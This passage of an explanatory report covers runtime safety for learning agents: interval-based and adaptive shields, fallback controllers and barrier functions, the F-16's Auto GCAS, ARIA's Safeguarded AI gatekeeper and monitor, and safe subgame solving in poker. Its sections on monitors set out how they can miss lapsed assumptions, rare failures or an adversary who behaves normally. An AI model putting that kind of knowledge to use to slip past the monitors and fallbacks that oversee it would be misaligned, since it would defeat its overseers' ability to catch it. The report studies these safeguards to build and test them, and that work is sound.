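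Declaring the division in advance also solves the problem in Heck and colleagues' example of the two places, where no single shield could permit every acceptable agent. Under this shield, an agent assigns a budget of 1 to the place where it wants to be reckless and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5, the limit. An agent that wants to be reckless in both would need an average of 1, which is above the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying the shield is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent can earn as much reward under the shield as the best policy that is safe in this sense, apart from an error that shrinks as the worst-case risks are computed more exactly.

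The guarantee applies only if every true probability lies inside its interval. To be 95% sure of this for a model with 1,000 intervals, the engineers have to limit each interval's chance of error to 0.005%. By Hoeffding's formula, the upper bound at the pond then rises from 0.196 to about 0.26. Counting also can't rule out an event that nobody has seen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designers know which transitions are possible or that any transition that exists has a minimum probability. The guarantee still doesn't cover a barrier that has no state in the model.

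The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields built from plain estimates often missed the required safety level on small and moderate samples, even while the agents earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met that level whenever they could be built, and rewards approached those under a fully known model as the number of samples grew. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet the required safety level. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes in each of three runs, too few to tell a 5% violation rate from a 10% one, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measured rates are.

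Much of the loss in reward comes from assuming an adversary who picks the worst slip probability afresh at each step. The pond has a single slip probability, and the model's estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the dangerous direction at once. The shield therefore protects against combinations of bad luck that would almost never occur in a real park.

### Updating the model while the agent acts

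Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator, where falling into the pond does no harm, but a robot already at work has to learn from its own trips. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), the designers know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent counts what follows each action. Every 1,000 episodes by default, a program uses these counts to recalculate the probability intervals, then builds a new shield from the intervals. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%, even under the worst values in the intervals.

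Used this way, worst-case reasoning can keep the agent from correcting its estimate of a risk. At the pond, the upper bound of 0.196 blocks the fast move, so the robot never collects the data that would narrow the interval. The move stays forbidden even if its true risk is 1%. An optimistic shield would use the lower bound of 0.004 and allow the move, and the robot would learn the true risk by taking it.

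As a compromise, the method lets the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick at random from all actions, safe or not. When the experimenters limited random choices to allowed actions, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes because they stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable path. Random unshielded steps may be tolerable for a cheap robot in an empty yard, but approvers could hardly accept them beside a pond or a road, where the data would have to come from a simulator or a fenced test site.

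In most environments, adaptive shields led to about as many violations during training as shields built from the true probabilities, over 100 repetitions of each set-up. The settings made a large difference, though not always in the expected direction. In an environment where an ant has to get round a predator, rebuilding the shield every 250 episodes left a final policy that was unsafe in 9.7% of episodes, against 4.0% with a rebuild every 2,000. In another, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the same change raised the unsafe share from 0% to 8.2% and the reward from −2.32 to 12.92.

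The length of the shield's lookahead mattered more. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a road that offers more reward but carries a small risk of harm at each of 100 steps. Shields with a lookahead of up to 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in harm. A 100-step lookahead reduced this to 0.0%, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

Worst-case estimates didn't reliably produce safer behaviour either. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Other routes then looked riskier only because the agent had less data about them, and the shield kept it on the first route, though a safer one may have existed. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

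The method also assumes that the probabilities never change. Suppose the delivery robot counts skids on the open path, where they do no harm, and uses the same figure beside the pond. After it has recorded 20 skids in 1,000 moves, the path freezes and the true chance of a skid rises to 20%. If the robot then skids 20 times in 100 icy moves, the combined estimate is 40 in 1,100, or 3.6%, with a 95% upper bound of 7.7%. A shield with a 15% threshold still permits the fast move. The older data has narrowed the interval around an outdated estimate, and the robot would be safer if it discarded the data from its older trips.

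### Learning the model from nothing

Sometimes the designers don't know which transitions are possible. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) infer an automaton from the agent's record of actions and observations, and regularly rebuild the shield from it. Their algorithm starts with a separate state for every history and merges histories that appear to have the same consequences. Merging lets the shield generalise. If two corridors have behaved alike so far and the agent hits a wall in one, the shield can block the same action in the other before the agent tries it there.

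The standard algorithm merges two histories unless the data contradict it. Early in training, this produces many false matches, so the shield blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues merge two histories only if the agent has seen the same long sequence of events follow both. They also count any untried action as safe, because a shield that blocked everything unfamiliar would block nearly everything at first. As a result, the agent has to have most kinds of accident at least once. Their proof of safety holds only in the limit, once the agent has explored all the actions the shield allows, and only if the system responds deterministically to the combined actions of agent and environment.

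In a car-racing simulation, the shield cut training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77%. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without damage rose from 57% to 100%. The results were much weaker in a small grid shared with a randomly moving robot. Unsafe training episodes there fell from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controller was safe in 73% of tests, compared with 80% for an agent trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that false matches blocked useful exploration. A shield like this makes accidents rarer during training, which helps if some accidents are tolerable.

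### Handing over to a fallback

Updating a model takes data, and a robot that meets ice at the pond's edge may have only two seconds to react. Control engineers designed the Simplex architecture for this situation. An untrusted controller normally drives the robot, with a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to have checked it thoroughly. A switching rule determines at each moment which one drives. As with a worst-case shield, the untrusted controller can change without a new approval, because the approvers rely only on the fallback and the switching rule.

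The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still recover. For the robot beside the pond, the fallback is to brake. Let *v* be its speed, *b* its braking deceleration and Δ the time between checks. If the untrusted controller can't exceed speed *v*, it may keep control as long as the distance to the edge satisfies:

$$d \ge v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 2 metres per second, with a check every half second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot has to switch to the fallback 3 metres from the water's edge. It covers up to 1 metre before the next check and needs 2 more to stop. A rule that waited for visible danger, say 1 metre from the edge, would switch too late for any fallback to stop the robot.

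*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) defines the requirement more generally. A backup policy must keep the robot within the safety limits for a fixed time and, by the end of that time, bring it into a set of states that it never leaves under that policy. Standing still on dry ground is one such state. A state is recoverable if the backup policy achieves this when started from it, and the switching rule must keep the robot in recoverable states.

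This guarantee also relies on a model. On wet leaves the deceleration might fall to 0.5, which doubles the braking distance to 4 metres, so a robot that switches at 3 metres would go into the pond. Engineers could always assume wet leaves and switch at 5 metres, but the robot would then make many needless stops in summer. Handing over to the fallback helps only because its task is simple, so it depends on fewer assumptions than a planner that handles the whole job.

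### Control barrier functions and libraries of fallbacks

Switching is abrupt, because the untrusted controller has full control until the moment it has none. A control barrier function lets a filter correct it gradually. The designers choose a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the pond. The filter then restricts how fast *h* may fall:

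$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

If the robot can set its speed directly and α is 0.5 per second, the rule limits its speed towards the water to 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, and to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre. The robot has to slow down as it approaches, so it never reaches the edge. When the agent proposes a movement that breaks the rule, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted movement closest to the proposed one. A heavy robot can't change speed instantly, so *h* has to account for its braking distance. Kim and colleagues note that, for complicated machines, it is difficult to find a function that always leaves some permitted movement.

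They avoid the search by simulating fallbacks while the robot runs. Their filter holds a library of simple manoeuvres, and at each control step it predicts where each one would take the robot over the next few seconds. It discards any manoeuvre whose predicted path breaks a safety limit. Each remaining manoeuvre gives a barrier condition, which defines a set of permitted movements, and the filter picks the manoeuvre with the largest set. It then applies the permitted movement closest to the main controller's command. The simulations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

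One test puts a robot in a simulated hospital corridor with 50 moving people and two or three stretchers that fill its width. The stretchers travel at 3.0 metres per second and the robot at no more than 2.85. The robot can't pass or outrun them, and it would block them if it stopped, so it has to move into a side room. The library contained stopping, reversing, twelve evasive directions, and routes into nearby rooms that the software computed at runtime. The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 trials, collided or ran out of permitted movements in 12, and ran out of time in 2. The filter needed about 8 milliseconds per step.

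The best competing filter succeeded in 14 trials. Its only backup manoeuvre was to retrace the robot's route, which was bound to fail against faster stretchers, so that comparison mostly confirms that the scenario needs a side room. A more informative comparison is with a variant that had the same library but chose the manoeuvre that altered the main controller's command least. It succeeded in 1 trial out of 100. Kim and colleagues observe that this way of choosing tends to favour restrictive conditions, which leave the robot less room to act later. Keeping options open was far more successful here, although minimal interference is a natural aim for a shield with an accurate model.

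They also give a condition that guarantees the library contains a safe manoeuvre. If some manoeuvre would keep the robot at least half a metre from every obstacle, the library needs one whose path stays less than half a metre from it throughout. In tight spaces the clearance shrinks, so the library has to be denser. In the hospital, the simulation covers only 7.2 seconds, and a manoeuvre that is safe for that long may still lead into a dead end. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only for libraries of true backup policies, under further conditions on their barrier functions and with fixed dynamics and constraints.

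### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used an automatic fallback in fighter aircraft since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop, pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Fast turns can make a pilot faint or lose track of which way is up, and a working aircraft then flies into the ground. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

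The pilot is the untrusted controller, and the pull-up is the fallback. According to SOFREP, a military news site, the system decides when to switch by continuously comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile from onboard elevation data. Air Combat Command's design rules are that the system should prevent ground collisions and should activate only when it has to. These rules conflict because pulling up early gives more protection against hitting the ground, but it would disrupt the low flying the aircraft is meant for, and pilots would stop trusting the system. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system, which a strict Simplex design would not allow.

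AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. Neither source is dated, so the difference may be one later rescue. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under acceleration and would probably have died if the system had not flown the recovery.

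The totals still don't give a success rate, since they leave out flying hours, unneeded activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The claim that it can prevent 98% of these crashes comes from AFRL, its developer. Auto GCAS also works in an unusually favourable environment, with advantages that the robot in the hospital corridor lacked. Mountains don't move or react to the aircraft, surveyors have mapped them, and there is nearly always open sky above.

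### The monitor and the backup in Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to extend this kind of protection to much more capable systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within an agreed specification. AI tools would help experts write a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and search for a proof that the system keeps the probability of harm below a limit. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

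The runtime plan resembles Simplex. A high-performance policy would normally be in control, and a verifier would check its decisions in real time. When verification failed, a backup policy would take over that performed less well but had stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. Meanwhile, a monitor would compare incoming data with the model, especially the claims the safety proof relied on. The guarantees would cover a limited period, as in the hospital corridor.

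ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part of the programme, which included the backup policies, but dropped it before choosing a team. In November 2025, it explained that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, published in May 2026, moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The new thesis keeps runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. The change reflects a judgement about where public money was useful and is not evidence of whether the backup design would work.

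### Noticing that the assumptions have lapsed

A monitor can detect an error most easily when it observes something the model rules out completely. The tank's model allows an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. If the volume in the tank rises by 3 litres in a second, either the model or a sensor is wrong, and one such reading is enough reason to hand control to the fallback.

Checking a predicted probability takes a run of observations. On the frozen path, the model's predicted chance of a skid is 2%. If that were right, three or more skids in 20 moves would happen about 0.7% of the time, so an alarm set at three skids would go off falsely about once in 140 blocks of 20 moves. On ice with a 20% chance of skidding, the same alarm goes off in 79% of blocks. The change didn't show in the combined record of 1,100 moves because that record averaged the ice with months of dry weather. A shorter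 block detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms, each of which stops the agent unnecessarily.

Dalrymple suggests monitoring the quantities that a safety proof depends on. This is more useful than counting falls into the pond, because it can reveal ice before the robot falls in. The robot's switching distance depends on a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which the robot can measure at every ordinary stop at a kerb. If it measures 0.5 this morning, it can lengthen its switching distance before it reaches the park.

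This kind of monitoring fails for rare events. If the model puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 per move and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the robot will make about 1,000 moves on average before the first failure, which may already cause the harm the monitoring was meant to prevent. A thief who behaves like an ordinary pedestrian until the robot is alone would also pass every statistical test. For these dangers, the approvers have to rely on pessimistic assumptions made in advance.

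An alarm helps only if the fallback doesn't depend on the assumption that has just failed. If ice makes the planner's model wrong, for example, it also makes the expected braking distance wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this problem by verifying each backup manoeuvre offline under the starting conditions and then changing the conditions. In the hospital experiments, the filters with only one backup manoeuvre failed even though that manoeuvre had passed the offline check.

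### When no fallback is safe

Some agent will eventually reach a state in which every manoeuvre it knows breaks a limit. Robots usually stop by default, but stopping is safe only where nothing will run into them. In the hospital corridor, it leaves the robot in the path of a stretcher, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Asking a person for help would take longer than the few seconds available.

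When no option appears safe, the methods in this section choose the least bad one by different measures. If no action meets its safety threshold, the adaptive shield allows those whose estimated chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available. Kim and colleagues' filter runs the manoeuvre with the largest predicted margin, which in a collision means the one that breaks the limit by the least. They call this a best effort and claim no guarantee.

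Neither measure distinguishes between harms unless the designers make it do so. If *h* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, hitting a wall and hitting a patient count the same. The approvers should therefore rank harms beforehand, for example by treating any contact with a person as worse than damage to the robot. They should also test the emergency rule as carefully as the normal one.

The robot can also act before its last option disappears. A filter that simulates a library of manoeuvres at every step already has a count of those that would still work. If that count drops from nine to one, the robot can slow down or turn back. This lowers performance somewhat when nothing would have gone wrong, and the approvers can decide in advance how much loss to accept.

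## Re-solving part of a game against an opponent

Shields and fallback controllers plan from the present state onward. When the delivery robot reaches the pond, its chance of falling in depends on its position and speed, regardless of its route. An opponent with hidden information makes planning harder. In poker, a program has to respond to a bet without seeing the opponent's cards, and a good opponent chooses which hands to bet partly based on how the program responds.

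Researchers who build poker programs have worked out how to change an approved strategy under these conditions. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to solve in advance, so a program solves a simplified version before play. This gives it a complete strategy, called the blueprint, which corresponds to the approved policy. During play, the program computes a more detailed strategy for the subgame it has reached, meaning the rest of the game after a given public point.

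These games are zero-sum, so whatever one player wins the other loses. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. A best response is the strategy that does best against a known, fixed strategy. Exploitability measures how much more a strategy loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a player with zero exploitability who alternates seats can't lose on average to anyone. This requires caution. In his chess example, such a player prefers a move that wins a pawn against every reply to one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one of them.

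### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game to explain the difficulty. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent can sell the coin, which ends the game, or play on. If the opponent plays on, the program either guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. The table gives the opponent's winnings in dollars, which are the program's losses.

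| Coin | Opponent sells | Program guesses Heads | Program guesses Tails | Program forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the program never forfeits and guesses Heads with probability *p*. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2*p* to an opponent who saw Heads and 2*p* − 1 to one who saw Tails. An opponent who knows *p* picks the better of selling and playing in each case, so its best average result is:

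$$V(p) = \tfrac12 \max(0.5,\; 1-2p) + \tfrac12 \max(-0.5,\; 2p-1) = \left|\,p - \tfrac14\,\right|$$

The program does best by guessing Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three quarters of the time, which holds the opponent to an average of 0. The opponent can average 0.25 if the program always guesses Tails and 0.75 if it always guesses Heads. Since the result at the optimum is 0, *V*(*p*) is also the exploitability of the program's strategy.

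Swapping the selling prices, so that Heads sells for −0.50 and Tails for 0.50, changes the program's best strategy to guessing Heads three quarters of the time, even though the subgame where it guesses is unchanged. The opponent has already declined to sell by then, but the right guess still depends on the selling prices because they determine which coins a good opponent plays on with. A program that looks only at the guessing subgame cannot tell the two versions apart.

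### Trusting the blueprint's picture of the opponent

In Brown and Sandholm's example, the program's blueprint guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. Forfeiting always loses, so the blueprint can clearly be improved. Against it, the opponent expects 0 from playing on with Heads and 0.50 from playing on with Tails. The opponent's best response is to sell Heads and play on with Tails, which earns 0.50 either way.

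The blueprint also includes a strategy for the opponent, which plays on three quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. The most obvious way to refine the program's guess is to assume that the opponent has followed this strategy. The probability of Heads after the opponent plays on is then:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.5} = 0.6$$

Heads is the more likely side, so the program always guesses Heads. If the opponent follows the blueprint, the program wins about 0.19 per game on average, where it used to lose about 0.06. But the refinement has made the program more exploitable than its blueprint was, because an opponent who notices the change can sell every Heads, play on with every Tails and average 0.75.

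Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving. The program's calculation about the coin is correct under its assumption about the opponent, and that assumption may have been true when the program made it, but the opponent can change its behavior. The method therefore can't guarantee a result against an adversary, though it can do well against an opponent who doesn't adapt.

### Giving the opponent an opt-out

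A safer method, called resolving, drops the assumption about how the opponent reached the subgame. The program adds an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame, where the opponent, who has seen the coin, can enter or take a fixed payoff and leave. That payoff is the most the opponent could have made in the subgame against the blueprint, which is 0 with Heads and 0.50 with Tails. The program solves this enlarged game, often called a gadget game, and uses its own strategy from the solution.

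Because of the opt-out, the program must defend against both kinds of opponent at once. If it always guessed Heads, an opponent with Tails would enter and make 1 instead of 0.50. If the program never forfeits and guesses Heads with probability *p*, it needs 1 − 2*p* ≤ 0 and 2*p* − 1 ≤ 0.5 so that neither kind of opponent gains by entering. It must therefore guess Heads between a half and three quarters of the time. Within that range, the opponent's best result in the whole game varies from 0.25 to 0.50.

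Resolving therefore never makes the program worse than its blueprint here, but it may not make it better, because the blueprint, including its forfeits, is one of the solutions. According to Brown and Sandholm, the inventors of resolving mainly wanted to save memory. A program could store only the opponent's values at the start of each subgame and reconstruct a strategy from them when needed.

### The safety theorem

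In any two-player zero-sum game, re-solving is guaranteed to produce a combined strategy that is no more exploitable than the blueprint. The guarantee applies when the opt-out payoffs are the opponent's best-response values against the blueprint, and the program plays an equilibrium of the gadget game in the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else.

To see why, let *I* be what the opponent privately knows on entering the subgame, such as the coin or a poker hand. Let *v*(*I*) be the most the opponent can make from there against the blueprint, and *v′*(*I*) the most it can make against the new strategy. The margin is the difference, *M*(*I*) = *v*(*I*) − *v′*(*I*).

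An equilibrium strategy in the gadget game leaves no margin negative. The program could always copy the blueprint, which would hold the opponent to the opt-out payoff with every hand, so an equilibrium strategy must do at least as well overall. If it left a margin negative, the opponent could beat the opt-out payoffs on average by entering with that hand and opting out with all the others.

Now let the opponent play its best response to the combined strategy, and let *r*(*I*) be the probability that it enters the subgame with *I*. Outside the subgame it still faces the blueprint. If the program went back to the blueprint inside the subgame as well, the opponent could play the same way up to that point and then collect *v*(*I*) in place of *v′*(*I*). Its total would rise by the sum of *r*(*I*)*M*(*I*), and that total can't exceed what a best response makes against the blueprint. Therefore:

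$$\text{exploitability(new)} \;\le\; \text{exploitability(blueprint)} - \sum_I r(I)\, M(I)$$

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, which proves the theorem. The formula also shows that a large margin adds nothing in a case where the opponent would never enter the subgame, because *r*(*I*) is zero there.

This is a relative guarantee of the kind described in the first section, so a safe refinement of a bad blueprint may still be bad. The guarantee is strong, however, because it holds against any strategy the opponent might adopt. It requires exact opt-out values, an exact solution and a complete list of the opponent's possible moves. It also requires that the opponent's gain equal the program's loss. Li and Huang (2026) explain in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that this is why the argument fails with three or more players.

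### Margins and gifts

Resolving accepts any solution with no negative margin. A later method, maxmargin, chooses the solution that maximizes the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, the margin is 2*p* − 1 with Heads and 1.5 − 2*p* with Tails. The smaller of the two is largest at *p* = 5/8, where both are 0.25, so the program guesses Heads five eighths of the time.

The opponent's best result falls from 0.50 to 0.375, a drop of only half the margin, because the program's improvement matters only against Tails, which comes up half the time. The opponent still sells every Heads for 0.50, so the effort spent on defending against Heads is wasted.

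Reach subgame solving corrects part of this. Against the blueprint, an opponent who plays on with Heads gets 0 when it could have sold for 0.50. Brown and Sandholm call the difference a gift. The program can let the value of playing on with Heads rise to as much as 0.50, because the opponent would still gain nothing by choosing it over selling. Adding the gift to the opt-out payoff for Heads relaxes that constraint and lets the program concentrate more on Tails.

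With the gift included, resolving allows any *p* from 1/4 to 3/4. This range now includes the optimum, but resolving doesn't guarantee that the program will select it. Combining the gift with maxmargin gives *p* = 1/2 and reduces the opponent's best result to 0.25.

| Program's strategy | Chance of guessing Heads | Opponent's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeits | 0.50 |
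| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Resolving | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Optimum | 1/4 | 0 |

In poker, playing on with a two and a seven of different suits is an obvious gift to the opponent. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), the paper on the program Libratus, points out that a player dealt this hand should fold at once. Older methods still guard against the hand deep into the game. Reach solving lets it become slightly more profitable there, because the increase won't make up for the cost of getting that far.

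### Judging the rule in every subgame

A program's refinements to different subgames should be judged together, even though it re-solves only the subgames that come up, because the opponent can anticipate how it will re-solve them. If the program will re-solve whatever subgame it reaches, its strategy for the whole game is the same as if it had re-solved them all beforehand.

Brown and Sandholm use a second version of Coin Toss to show what can go wrong. After the opponent plays on, a public random event sends both players to one of two identical guessing subgames, each with probability one half. The blueprint guesses Heads half the time in both, and the opponent's best result is 0.25. If the program re-solves only the first subgame, it can always guess Tails there. An opponent with Heads then gets 1 in the first subgame and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.50, which is no more than it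 would get by selling. The opponent's best result over the whole game falls to 0.

The same reasoning applies to the second subgame. If the program always guesses Tails in both, playing on with Heads is worth 1, twice the selling price, and the opponent is back to 0.25. Each refinement is an improvement on its own, but the two together gain nothing. With slightly different payoffs, the outcome would be worse than the blueprint. If the opponent lost only 0.25 by selling Tails, its best result would rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

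The program has counted the same gift twice. To prevent this, Brown and Sandholm divide each gift among the subgames that could use it. In this example, the opponent may earn at most 0.50 with Heads in each subgame, so playing on never earns more than selling. A gift can also shrink when the program re-solves the part of the game it came from, so Brown and Sandholm count only alternatives that would have ended the game immediately, because later re-solving cannot change their payoffs.

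The delivery robot has the same weakness if its rule is to use the park whenever Mill Street is closed, because a thief can close the street and wait in the park. Its approvers need to examine the rule at every junction where it could apply, including those the robot hasn't reached.

The usual definition of a near-equilibrium covers only fixed strategies, but a program that computes its moves during play may never have a fixed strategy written down. Schmid and colleagues generalised the definition to cover search algorithms and their worst-case behaviour. Their definition gives approvers an exact standard for testing such a program.

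### Replacing upper bounds with estimates

Exact opt-out values come from the blueprint's performance against a best response, so they include all the blueprint's mistakes. In Coin Toss they are 0 and 0.50, whereas the optimal values are 0.50 and −0.50. If the program used the optimal values as opt-out payoffs, the two constraints would leave only *p* = 1/4, so knowing the opponent's optimal values is enough to recover the best strategy.

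A program can often estimate these values well even when its blueprint is poor. For a small poker game called flop hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. One player's strategy from the abstraction could lose 112 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Yet the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 thousandths for the other player's expected winnings, close to the true figure of 37.

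They therefore replaced the upper bounds with estimates. If each estimate is within Δ of the true value, maxmargin produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing play in the subgames alone. This guarantee is no longer relative to the blueprint, so bad estimates can make the program worse than the blueprint, though accurate ones can make it far better.

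Treating estimates as exact also causes problems. Suppose an opponent's values with two hands are about 1 and 10. One candidate strategy reduces them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another gives 1.01 and 0. A method that rules out any negative margin picks the first, though the second is probably much better, because the estimates aren't accurate to two decimal places. Brown and Sandholm's distributional method treats the opt-out payoffs as random quantities spread around the estimates, which lets the program accept a tiny loss against one hand for a large gain against another.

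### Moves the blueprint never considered

Designers leave out most of the opponent's moves to make a game small enough to solve. The blueprint might include a bet of $100 but not one of $101. Older programs rounded the bet to the nearest size in the blueprint and responded to that size instead. The delivery robot similarly classified a barrier as a parked van.

Nested solving instead adds the actual bet to the game and computes a reply to it. The new strategy becomes part of the blueprint for the rest of the hand, and the program repeats the process if the opponent makes another unfamiliar bet. This gives up some safety because the blueprint contains no strategy for play after a $101 bet, so there is no approved behaviour for the new strategy to match or beat, and no exact opt-out payoff. The program estimates this payoff as what the opponent could have made by sticking to the bets in the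 blueprint. Brown and Sandholm find that the estimate is close enough as long as the blueprint includes a few nearly optimal bets.

To test this, they gave one player of flop hold'em three bet sizes and the other a blueprint without the middle one. Rounding left the second player exploitable by 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With nested solving, the figure was 150 for resolving, 122 for maxmargin and 119 for reach-maxmargin. In this case, following the approved strategy through rounding left the player far more exploitable than departing from it with a weaker guarantee. However, the test covered only one missing bet size, and the opponent could make only the kinds of moves the rules included.

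### Exploitability in practice

Brown and Sandholm also measured how well each method repairs a blueprint that groups similar card combinations. In large flop hold'em, the blueprint sorted 1,286,792 situations per betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets and treated everything in a bucket alike. Re-solving began as soon as the dealer dealt the shared cards, and considered each hand separately. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

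| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Resolving with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Reach solving with distributional estimates | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

With the best blueprint, unsafe solving produced a strategy nearly ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. But it beat all the strictly safe methods in the other two columns and in all six tests on two other poker games, so those eight results alone would have favored it over the strictly safe methods. In one of those games, with 20,000 buckets, its exploitability was 79.3, compared with 233.5 for reach-maxmargin.

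Keeping the strict guarantee therefore meant losing some of the available improvement, often more than half. Using estimates recovered most of that loss. Their worst result was 30.1, with the best blueprint. Strict resolving reached 23.1 there, but 30.1 was still better than leaving the blueprint unchanged, and adding gifts and distributions lowered it to 9.8. None of these estimates made a blueprint worse in the tests, but the theory does not rule that out.

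Dividing the gifts safely also limited their benefit. The shared cards in flop hold'em can fall in 1,755 ways, so each subgame received a tiny share, and reach-maxmargin was barely better than maxmargin. When Brown and Sandholm let every subgame use the full gift, exploitability with 30,000 buckets fell further, from 18.8 to 16.4. In another test, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 worked best, and multiplying them by 100,000 was worse than using no gifts.

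### Libratus

These methods were central to Libratus. It followed its blueprint for the first two rounds of betting, where the blueprint was very detailed. From the third round on, or sooner if the remaining game was small enough, it re-solved the subgame in real time, and again after each opposing bet. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), starting earlier would have taken too much computation because its subgames always ran to the end of the game. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a rival program that re-solved at every decision. Another Libratus module added missing branches to the stored blueprint, guided by the bets its opponents made.

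In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, with $200,000 in prize money for the humans. The Libratus paper reports that the program won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $14.70 with the match's $100 big blind.

The professionals had money at stake and nearly three weeks to look for weaknesses, which makes them a better test than a fixed set of opponents. However, nobody can calculate Libratus's exploitability in the full game, and we can't tell from the match how much safe solving contributed compared with the blueprint or the added branches. The version that won also used estimated opt-out values. The Libratus paper describes nested solving as provably safe based on the 2Δ bound, which allows the program to become more exploitable than its blueprint.

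### Choosing among equally safe solutions

A gadget game usually has infinitely many solutions, and an ordinary solver returns whichever one it reaches. In Coin Toss, resolving could return a strategy that gives the opponent 0.25 or one that gives it 0.50. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that, in general, solutions that are equally good in the gadget game can differ widely in the full game.

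Part of the trouble is that a solution to the gadget game can include bad play against any hand with which the opponent always opts out. The program loses nothing in the gadget game by playing badly against such a hand, but the hand may turn up often in the full game. Kubíček and colleagues make the opponent enter with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, in proportion to how often that hand would get there under the blueprint, and then shrink that fraction towards zero. The result is still a solution to the original gadget game, so the safety theorem applies.

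The blueprint thus serves as a tie-breaker among safe strategies, whereas unsafe solving assumes that the opponent follows it. In Coin Toss the tie-breaker happens to be misleading. The blueprint brings Heads into the subgame more often than Tails, so the refined solution guesses Heads as often as safety allows, three quarters of the time. The program no longer forfeits, but it is as exploitable as before, because the opponent can still make 0.50.

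The results in tests were much better than in this example. Kubíček and colleagues tried 25 blueprints from different stages of training and 20 random ones in each of three small games, Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice. The refinement never made the outcome noticeably worse and sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but did worse as the blueprints improved, much as it had in large flop hold'em. Resolving with the blueprint as tie-breaker performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept the guarantee. The solver needed more iterations to converge fully, but stopping early did no harm.

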